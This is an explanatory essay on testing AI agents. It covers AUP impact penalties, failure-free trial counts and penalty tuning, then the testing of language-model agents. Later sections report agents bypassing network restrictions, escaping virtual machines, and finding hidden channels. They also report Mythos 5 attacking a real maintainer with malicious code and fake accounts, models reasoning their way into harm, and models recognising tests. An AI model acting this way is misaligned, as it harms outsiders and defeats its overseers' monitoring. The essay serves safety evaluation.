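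Training episodes are a poor substitute for new ones when evaluating an agent. In *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026) note that estimates from training data tend to be optimistic. They also found that performance can rise and fall so much during learning that the usual ways of picking a policy, such as keeping the last one, can select one far worse than the best. A good result at step 900,000 is therefore weak evidence of how the agent performs at step 1,000,000. The researchers recommend using separate validation episodes to choose the policy.

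AUP makes this test harder because a working agent never pursues its auxiliary rewards. To check the values it predicts for them, the designers have to run the agent on each auxiliary reward separately, with no penalty to restrain it. Even a perfect match between prediction and result shows only that the agent can predict its own results. If it has overlooked a better way to earn the reward, the two will still match, but both will be too low.

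### Small differences between large values

Suppose doing nothing is truly worth 100 and some action is worth 98, and each estimate may be off by up to 3, or about 3%. The estimate for doing nothing can then be anywhere from 97 to 103, and the estimate for the action anywhere from 95 to 101. The measured difference can therefore be anywhere from −4 to 8, when the correct answer is 2.

Because AUP uses the absolute difference, these errors don't average out. If they are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere in their range, a harmless action that is also worth 100 gets an average penalty of 2. The action that really lowers the value by 2 points gets an average penalty of about 2.6, so the penalty barely distinguishes the two actions.

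Trained agents often have to work with gaps this small. Nagarajan and colleagues cite an agent for the game Seaquest whose values averaged 15, while the values of its best two actions differed by only 0.04 on average. A 1% error in a value of 15 is nearly four times that gap.

Errors that both estimates share cancel in the subtraction, so they do no harm. *ADDQ* (2025) makes a similar point about overestimation in general, which misleads an agent when it differs locally. Designers should therefore test the differences directly. They can start many runs from the same state, take the action in half and the no-op in the other half, and then pursue the auxiliary reward. If returns vary between runs with a standard deviation of 10, measuring the difference to within 1 point at 95% confidence takes about 770 runs of each kind. A simulator can restore the starting state for all 1,540 runs, but in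 a real house somebody has to put everything back after each one, and testing an action that breaks a vase would destroy about 770 vases.

### Checks that use only the logs

A cheaper check needs no new runs. In a correct set of Q-values, each value equals the expected reward plus the discounted value of what follows, so designers can look for violations in the data they already have:

$$\epsilon(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma\, Q(s',a') \,\right]$$

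This quantity is the Bellman error. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, show that it can be small when the values are badly wrong. If every estimate is 100 points too high and the discount factor is 0.99, the Bellman error is only 1, because the next state's estimate is also too high. Estimates that are off by just 1 point, up or down at random, also have an average absolute Bellman error of 1.

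A uniform error of 100 wouldn't affect the unscaled AUP penalty, but missing data would. For example, the logs for the vase that gives 1 point per step while intact might contain one drop but nothing that happened afterwards. The agent may then value the drop at 9 and the state after it at 10. With a reward of 0 for the drop and a discount factor of 0.9, the Bellman error is 0, although both true values are 0.

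van der Laan and Kallus (2025), in *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, propose a weaker check that is easier to carry out. It groups states by their predicted value and compares the average prediction in each group with the average of reward plus discounted next value. This reveals systematic over- or underestimation, which a simple rescaling can then correct. But errors within a group can cancel. A predictor that gives every state a value of 50 can pass when half the states are worth 0 and half are worth 100. van der Laan and Kallus call calibration a minimal requirement, not a guarantee of accuracy.

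### What the warm-up never visited

In a small world, designers can count how often the agent tried each action in each state and list the combinations it never tried. In larger worlds, they can instead measure how far each state is from the nearest one the agent has visited. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes several such measures for safety testing. One is the size of the largest region without a single sample. Since many regions may be unreachable, another measure tracks how much coverage grows with each new sample, and testing stops when growth is nearly zero. Growth can also stall because the agent's usual choices keep it out of a room it could enter.

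Theorists have a stricter standard, which resembles what AUP needs because it covers every possible reward function at once. *Fast active learning for pure exploration in reinforcement learning* (2020) defines it as

$$\Pr\left[\, \text{for every reward } r:\ V^{*}_{r}(s_1) - V^{\hat{\pi}_r}_{r}(s_1) \le \varepsilon \,\right] \ge 1 - \delta$$

Here $V^{*}_{r}(s_1)$ is the best value available from the starting state, and $\hat{\pi}_r$ is the policy that looks best in a model built from the exploration data. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) turns this into a stopping rule. The agent keeps an upper bound on its error over all policies and rewards, explores where the bound is largest, and stops when the bound at the starting state drops to $\varepsilon/2$.

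*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives a number of episodes that suffices for this guarantee. Its leading term is $H^5 S^2 A / \varepsilon^2$, for $H$ steps per episode, $S$ states, $A$ actions and an allowed shortfall of $\varepsilon$. For a gridworld with 20 steps, 50 states, 5 actions and an allowed shortfall of 1 point, that is 40 billion episodes before constants. Turner and colleagues used 4,000. The theorem covers the worst possible world, so 4,000 may well have been enough, but the formula can't confirm that. The guarantee is also about total reward from the starting state, so estimates for a state the agent rarely reaches can remain poor.

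No warm-up covers everything, so designers must also decide what the agent does when it meets something new. An AUP agent should treat an unknown penalty as large, for example as a scaled penalty of 1, the penalty for destroying all its abilities. It will then usually stand still, and it can call for help. Lindner and colleagues suggest treating a high penalty as a sign that the designer should give feedback. If stopping is dangerous, the agent needs a fallback policy that experts have designed to be safe.

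This gives a practical criterion for coverage. If a robot takes 10,000 steps a day and 1% of them are unfamiliar, it will call for help 100 times a day, and its owner will soon stop answering. The criterion only works if the agent can tell what is unfamiliar, because a robot that mistakes a toddler for a cushion won't call for help.

### How many trials without a failure

Average accuracy reveals little about rare disasters, so designers also need to count failures. Suppose each trial fails with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance of $n$ trials in a row without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. To rule out a failure rate of $p$ or more with 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 5%:

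$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

The approximation works because $\ln 0.05$ is about −3 and, for small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is about $-p$.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials without a failure | Time at 10 minutes per trial |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 50 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 weeks |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 57 years |

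*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) applies the same formula to cars. It estimates that human drivers cause at most one fatal accident per 250 million kilometres. To show at 95% confidence that a self-driving car does no worse, engineers would have to drive it 750 million kilometres without a fatal accident. A single fatal accident would raise the required distance from $3/p$ to about $4.7/p$.

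The 95% means that an agent with a failure rate of $p$ would pass the test only 5% of the time. This protection disappears if designers keep adjusting the agent until it passes. If they test 20 versions, each with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000, there is a 64% chance that at least one gets through 3,000 trials without a failure. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) considers the possibility that developers have already tuned the system to pass. A related problem arises if the agent keeps learning during the trials, because the early trials tested a policy the agent no longer uses.

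Independence is hard to achieve too. If 3,000 trials consist of 300 different situations repeated ten times each, and repeating a situation always gives the same result, they count as 300 trials and rule out only a failure rate of 1 in 100. Nuclear engineers face the same difficulty. The protection system at Britain's Sizewell B power station had a target of one failure in 10,000 demands. Demonstrating that with 99% confidence takes about 46,000 independent tests without a failure. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) offers a theorem for checking how much of that confidence remains if the tests may not be independent.

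Side effects make it harder to decide when the warm-up is over. A trial counts as free of failures if nobody noticed one, but it may still have caused harms that nobody thought to look for, which are the kind side-effect methods are meant to address.

### Why simulated trials count only for the simulator

Three million simulated trials may take an afternoon, but they put an upper bound on the failure rate only in the simulator. If simulated vases never break, an agent that drops them will still pass every trial.

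Even when the simulator's error has a known limit, the agent may fail much more often in reality than in the simulator. Suppose the simulator misplaces at most 0.01% of the probability at each step and a trial lasts 100 steps. These errors accumulate as in the simulation bound, so the real failure rate could exceed the simulated one by almost 1 percentage point. The three million trials would then show that the agent fails less than once in a million runs in the simulator, but only that it fails no more than about once in a hundred runs in reality.

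Corso and colleagues describe importance sampling, which makes simulated tests more efficient. The designers make dangerous situations more common in simulation than in reality, then reduce the weight of each failure to compensate. If a toddler lies on the rug in 1 real run out of 10,000 and in 1 simulated run out of 10, each simulated collision with the toddler counts as a thousandth of a failure. This method needs far fewer trials, but it requires knowing how often toddlers lie on the rug in real runs.

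Simulated trials can add to the evidence that a real system is safe. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of self-driving cars, lets assessors start with some confidence, based partly on simulation, that the car meets its safety target, and then update it with results from driving on the road. That starting confidence should depend on how well the simulator has predicted real results before.

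### Choosing the penalty weight

Even an agent with perfect auxiliary values needs a penalty weight $\lambda$. Designers could start with a weight so high that the agent does nothing, then lower it in steps until the agent does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, warn that this "does not seem especially safe". The agent might do nothing through a million reductions, and the next one might skip the safe range and produce a dangerous plan. Lindner and colleagues repeat the warning for steps of a fixed size and extend it to other common tuning methods.

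A small example shows how this happens. A robot can do nothing, take a careful route that earns 10 points with a penalty of 10, or take a shortcut that earns 12 points with a penalty of 13. The designers begin at 1.6 and lower $\lambda$ by 0.5 each time:

| $\lambda$ | Do nothing | Careful route | Shortcut | The robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 0 | −6 | −8.8 | Do nothing |
| 1.1 | 0 | −1 | −2.3 | Do nothing |
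| 0.8 (skipped) | 0 | 2 | 1.6 | Careful route |
| 0.6 | 0 | 4 | 4.2 | Shortcut |

The robot takes the careful route only when $\lambda$ is between 0.67 and 1, and the designers jumped over that range. Smaller steps would have fixed this. But they wouldn't have helped if the warm-up had been too short and the robot had estimated the shortcut's penalty at 10.5 instead of 13. It would then have switched from doing nothing to the shortcut at a $\lambda$ of about 1.14, and it wouldn't have preferred the careful route at any value of $\lambda$.

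Armstrong and Levinstein fear that, even with a correct penalty, there is sometimes no safe range. If people can see that a powerful AI has done anything, that knowledge might affect economic policy or the future of AI, so every useful action would have a large impact.

*How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?* (Alexander Turner, writing as TurnTrout, 2020) gives a more hopeful result under stronger assumptions about when a wide gap must separate reasonable plans from catastrophic ones. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, every catastrophe has at least ten times the impact of any reasonable plan, and the best and worst reasonable plans differ by at least 0.3 in reward. Then, once a reasonable plan has become the agent's best option, designers can divide the penalty weight by nearly three before a catastrophe can become the best. Lowering the weight by 10% at a time would give them several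 chances to stop. They still have to begin with a high enough weight, and the tenfold ratio has to hold for the penalties the agent has learned, which depends on whether the warm-up worked.

In the first AUP gridworlds, Turner and colleagues found that lowering the penalty's weight until the agent became effective seemed to work. Those worlds were tiny, and a wrong step in them did no real harm. The 2023 review *Low impact agency* still calls the choice of weight an open problem, even when the penalty itself is correct.

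In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022) replace the weight with a slack, which is easier to judge. The slack is the amount of task performance the designer lets the agent give up to avoid side effects. If the fastest way to push a box across a room takes 100 seconds and the slack is 15 seconds, the agent picks the route with the fewest side effects among those that take at most 115 seconds. The agent learns what counts as a side effect from feedback or exploration after deployment, so the method is only for harms that people can tolerate while it learns, such as a dirty rug.

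### Testing in stages

Lindner and colleagues describe designers who test an agent in a series of environments that increasingly resemble the real one, correcting its weaknesses at each stage. A program that trades shares, for example, might first run on historical prices and then on deliberately extreme ones. A household robot might start in a simulator, move to a mock kitchen with plastic cups, and then work in the real kitchen at night with the cellar gate shut. Only after that would it work in a kitchen with people in it, with an overseer at the stop button.

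Each move also tests the previous stage. If the simulator's value differences were wrong by half in the mock kitchen, the designers have no reason to expect them to be more accurate in the real one. They should set the pass mark for each stage in advance, or they will be tempted to lower it.

Between stages, off-policy evaluation can estimate how a new policy would perform from records of an old one. The simplest version reweights the records. If the old policy turned left 10% of the time and the new one would do so 50% of the time, each recorded left turn counts five times. The weights multiply to about 95 trillion over a run of 20 such turns, so a single lucky run can dominate the estimate. Fitted Q-evaluation avoids these weights by learning the new policy's values from the records. Fujimoto and colleagues found it effective, but its errors depend on the learned model. Van der Laan and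 Kallus combine weights and a model in their calibration check, so that the average target is correct if either the weights or the model is correct.

None of these methods can evaluate an action the old controller never took, because the records contain no examples of it to reweight and a model's prediction would only be a guess.

### When to repeat the warm-up

Estimates go out of date when the world changes, and some changes can be detected from the robot's records. Suppose the prediction errors averaged 0 at the end of the warm-up, with a standard deviation of 10. The average over 100 independent new runs should stay within about 2 points of 0. If it drifts to −5, something has changed. A rising share of unfamiliar states is another warning sign.

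How much the agent has to relearn depends on the change. If a worn motor makes every job slower, many values may shrink together, and rescaling them with a little new data may be enough. Rescaling can't separate two states that the agent values equally, so it won't help when a family gets a cat or moves its vases to the floor. The agent then needs a new warm-up, at least for the affected states. The count of failure-free trials also starts again, because the old trials took place before the house changed.

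The most dangerous changes may not appear in the records. If the owners replace their plastic vases with glass ones, a robot that rarely touches vases will keep predicting its returns accurately until it knocks one over. Designers therefore need a list of events that require new tests regardless of the records, such as new furniture, a new resident, a repair to the robot or a change to its task.

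## The same choice for language-model agents

In a language-model agent, a large language model (a neural network trained to predict text) chooses the actions. The model reads a task and writes a command, for example to open a web page or run a program. Ordinary software carries out the command and returns the result as text, which the model uses to decide what to do next.

Language-model agents usually have no explicit table of values, so nobody can look up the agent's estimate for deleting a file and subtract its estimate for doing nothing. They also start with far more knowledge than the cleaning robot at the cellar stairs, because their training text includes many accounts of falls, floods and deleted databases.

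The rest of the dilemma also applies to language-model agents. Developers still train them by trial and error, scoring their attempts at tasks, and then let them work on live systems. The safeguard is alignment, meaning that the model reliably acts as its developers intend, but alignment itself takes training. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out that models in development may not have completed their safety and alignment training. Until they have, they need somewhere to practise. For some of this training, OpenAI uses sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers that carry out the model's actions, such as editing a presentation, and restrict their effects on the outside world.

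### Emulated tools and imagined web pages

A sandbox needs a working copy of every tool the agent might use, and a copy of a bank's payment system takes a long time to write. In 2023, Ruan, Dong and colleagues avoided this work with ToolEmu, in which a second language model imitates the tools. If the agent orders a bank transfer, the second model reads a description of the banking tool and writes a plausible reply, and no money moves. Another model then judges whether the agent did anything dangerous. The first version had 36 sets of tools and 144 test cases. Human reviewers judged that 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu found would also be failures in the real world.

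An agent can use the same technique to preview its own actions. In WebDreamer (Gu and colleagues, 2024), a language model describes what a web page would look like after each candidate action. The agent compares these predictions and carries out only the most promising action. Gu and colleagues wanted an alternative to trying several actions and backing out of the bad ones, because some actions on a live website, such as confirming a purchase, can't be undone. ReQueST's imagined trajectories served a similar purpose, but a language model can draw on training data about websites in general. It will still miss features unique to a particular site, such as a button labeled "preview" that places the order.

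Testers now use emulated tools for much longer tasks. Petri, an auditing tool released in 2025, has one model invent the tool results while another works on the task. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, used its own version to run simulated cybersecurity challenges of up to 200 turns. One rough measure of such an emulator's accuracy is how often the tested model notices that something is wrong. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that in 89% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated. The figure was 24% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and below 10% for six other models. A low figure doesn't prove that the emulator is accurate, since an incorrect result can still look plausible.

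Real material doesn't entirely solve this. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), OpenAI warns that a model can recognise even a simulation that starts from real, anonymised conversations, because the simulated tool replies contain inconsistencies. Newer models may recognise simulations that earlier ones did not.

### Training without the live internet

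On 20 September 2026, a model that OpenAI was training gained limited, unauthorized access to the live internet. Its task was to use a stored copy of the web to identify the author of a blog post. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that after its searches failed, the model found a gap in the network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot.

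In its safety case (its evidence-based argument that the training was safe), OpenAI had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was wrong. Monitoring did raise an alert, but the run didn't stop automatically as it was expected to, and someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

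OpenAI also says that the reward signal already penalised this behaviour correctly, but such a penalty takes effect only after the model has acted, as it did for the AUP and Atari agents.

OpenAI abandoned that run and paused all training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October, according to a company statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI has since built a control system that can stop a run's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

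OpenAI's current rule is to train its most advanced models without live internet access. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) bases this rule on the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security. During training, when alignment is least certain, the company relies more on isolation and monitoring. Once a model has passed a safety review and OpenAI's staff begin to use it, the company has to rely more on alignment.

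OpenAI replaces the live web with what it calls an offline world, a stored and indexed copy in which the models can still learn to browse, search and use applications. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the company considers live access unnecessary for training and for most evaluation. This is plausible for looking things up but harder to believe for anything that involves other people, because a stored page can't show how its owner would react to a message from the agent. Some of OpenAI's products browse and use apps for customers, so the models behind them will eventually have to deal with the live web, and by Schimpf and Fluri's argument they will not be fully prepared for it. The simulation gap remains, but under this rule a model first encounters it after more alignment training and a review.

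Isolation can also fail, which was never a concern with the gridworlds. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and the company concluded that it could not rely on sandboxing alone. Before it resumed training in October, it had teams of its own models look for weaknesses in the new system. They found a hidden channel between agents that were supposed to be separate, as well as ways to escape from virtual machines. They did not find a route to the internet that they could easily use while hiding from the monitors. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses and keeps running such tests. This is sensible because a stronger model may find a way out that the present ones missed.

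### A test with live access

AISI had made the opposite choice for its cybersecurity tests. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI tested models under permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters disabled, to find out what they could do. In July 2026 it asked Anthropic's model Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test's intended scope that affected real people and organisations.

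In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, who had nothing to do with the test, into accepting the code. AISI (2026), in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, says that no real-world harm resulted. AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in these tests.

During the run, the model described the people it was targeting as simulated "personas". This may have been an honest mistake, since the test confusingly placed a simulated target on the real internet. To test whether the model would have stopped if it had known better, Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the episode with emulated tools. On long tasks, a model works from a running summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, removed the misleading words, and added up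 to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person and the internet was real. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

With about four added details about the target, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked, that attacking would be out of scope and would harm a real person. But when the researchers let it continue the task, it kept attacking. It did so in all 25 runs even with all 16 details added, though the true rate could be as low as about 89%, at 95% confidence.

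An order had more effect than information. When the summary also included an order not to attack, the model attacked in 3 of 25 runs. That is still too many, but it suggests that designers should explicitly forbid an agent from touching something rather than rely on it to work out that doing so would be wrong. Like a hard-coded safety rule, though, an order covers only the dangers that someone has thought of.

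Five other models often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. The result depends somewhat on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and behaviour was clear in three models, including Mythos 5.

The models' written reasoning suggests how this can happen. Depending on the model, 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In the others, the model may have had the relevant knowledge without using it. When Mythos 5 did discuss whether the maintainer was real, it often argued badly. In 90% of its answers it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was simulated, although many human programmers keep such a file. All the clearly invalid arguments that the researchers found supported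 the conclusion that allowed the attack to continue. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training had favoured models whose conclusions let them finish the task. This remains a hypothesis because they had no access to the training details.

The lesson is a limited one: knowing that an action is harmful does not ensure that an agent avoids it. This resembles the vase problem more than the mop problem, because Mythos 5 could predict the harm when asked, and the prediction did not govern what it did. The experiments covered only cybersecurity challenges, with the usual protections off, and the replays were themselves simulated. They don't show that knowledge from text is useless. In a wider set of 100 simulated scenarios, several models stopped mainly because they judged an attack harmful or out of scope:

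| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
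| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last two rows have the same score but are not equally reassuring. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it met or expected practical difficulties, so it might attack where those difficulties are smaller. Opus 4.8's figure may also be too low, because most of its runs ended early when it reached the limit on how much text it could handle.

### When the agent suspects a test

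The newer Anthropic models, including Opus 5.5 with its perfect score, attacked less than Mythos 5, but they also suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment. Järviniemi and colleagues say this suspicion may explain the good behavior, so they cannot confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment.

The usual reasoning from a development environment assumes that the agent follows the same policy there as in the real world. If it can tell the two apart, it may have one policy for each. Suppose an agent fails with probability $p$ when it suspects nothing and never fails when it suspects a test, and that it suspects a test in a fraction $a$ of the trials. Its failure rate in testing is then $p(1-a)$, and the number of failure-free trials needed to rule out $p$ at 95% confidence grows from $3/p$ to

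$$n \approx \frac{3}{p\,(1-a)}$$

For a failure rate of 1 in 100, the number of tests needed rises from 300 to 3,000 if the agent suspects it is being tested in 90% of them, and no number is enough if it recognises every test.

This is the worst case, but suspicion can also have the opposite effect. An agent that thinks its surroundings are fake may do things it would never do to real people, in which case the test exaggerates the danger. GPT-6 Astra's 32% is hard to interpret because the model usually wrote that its tool results were fabricated. AISI left it out of the main analysis of the replays.

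Testers can't simply discard the runs in which a model suspects a test, because the model may not write its suspicions down. In the 100 scenarios, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, but when the researchers asked it afterwards what the task was for, it identified such a test 45% of the time. The question itself may have prompted some of those answers. Written reasoning may also become less informative. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let monitors catch an AI system's misbehaviour are weakening.

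Anthropic also looks inside the network for signs that the model suspects a test. Its system card (the safety report published with a model) for Mythos 5.2 gives the share of audit transcripts in which an investigator with tools for doing this could connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) quotes this share as 43%, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. He objects that the card hardly estimates how much, or in which direction, the awareness changed the model's behaviour. The objection is fair, because the 43% could include both a model that adds a remark about the test and a model that calls off an attack.

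Some evidence suggests that test awareness does not greatly improve behaviour. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs of test awareness than in GPT-6 Astra but similar results on most alignment tests. If awareness strongly improved behaviour, the scores would probably have risen. This is weak evidence, because the newer model might be less aligned but score as well because it is better at recognising tests. The replays of the AISI incident address a related question, whether Mythos 5 attacked because it believed that its target was simulated. Evidence that the target was real did not change its attack rate, so that belief seems to have mattered little.

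The best direct comparison is a November 2026 study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen at OpenAI, as described by Infobae. They tested whether six models respect warnings and compared the results with roughly similar situations in anonymised records of real programming work. The models voiced suspicion in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test runs and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones. All six behaved worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, which is the opposite of what we would expect if suspicion made them behave better.

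Hsu and Arnesen attribute much of this to what the models thought the test was for. Models that correctly guessed that it concerned warnings succeeded in 61.3% of attempts, compared with 22.8% for those that thought they were supposed to resist malicious instructions hidden in the material. The latter presumably took the warnings for part of the trick. Beliefs about a test can therefore have a large effect, but they don't always make a model look better. The test only approximately matched real use, and the sample was small, with six models from one company.

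Since the direction varies, testers can't correct for suspicion by subtracting a fixed amount. They can measure it in each new model and decide beforehand how much they will accept. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI recommends this to developers, with thresholds that block further progress.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model wrote that everything was simulated. Mythos 5 wrote that a real maintainer was simulated, and OpenAI has found models expressing similar beliefs in 0.76% of its internal traffic, where the work is real. An agent that misbehaves whenever it believes no real person is affected will do harm each time that belief is wrong.
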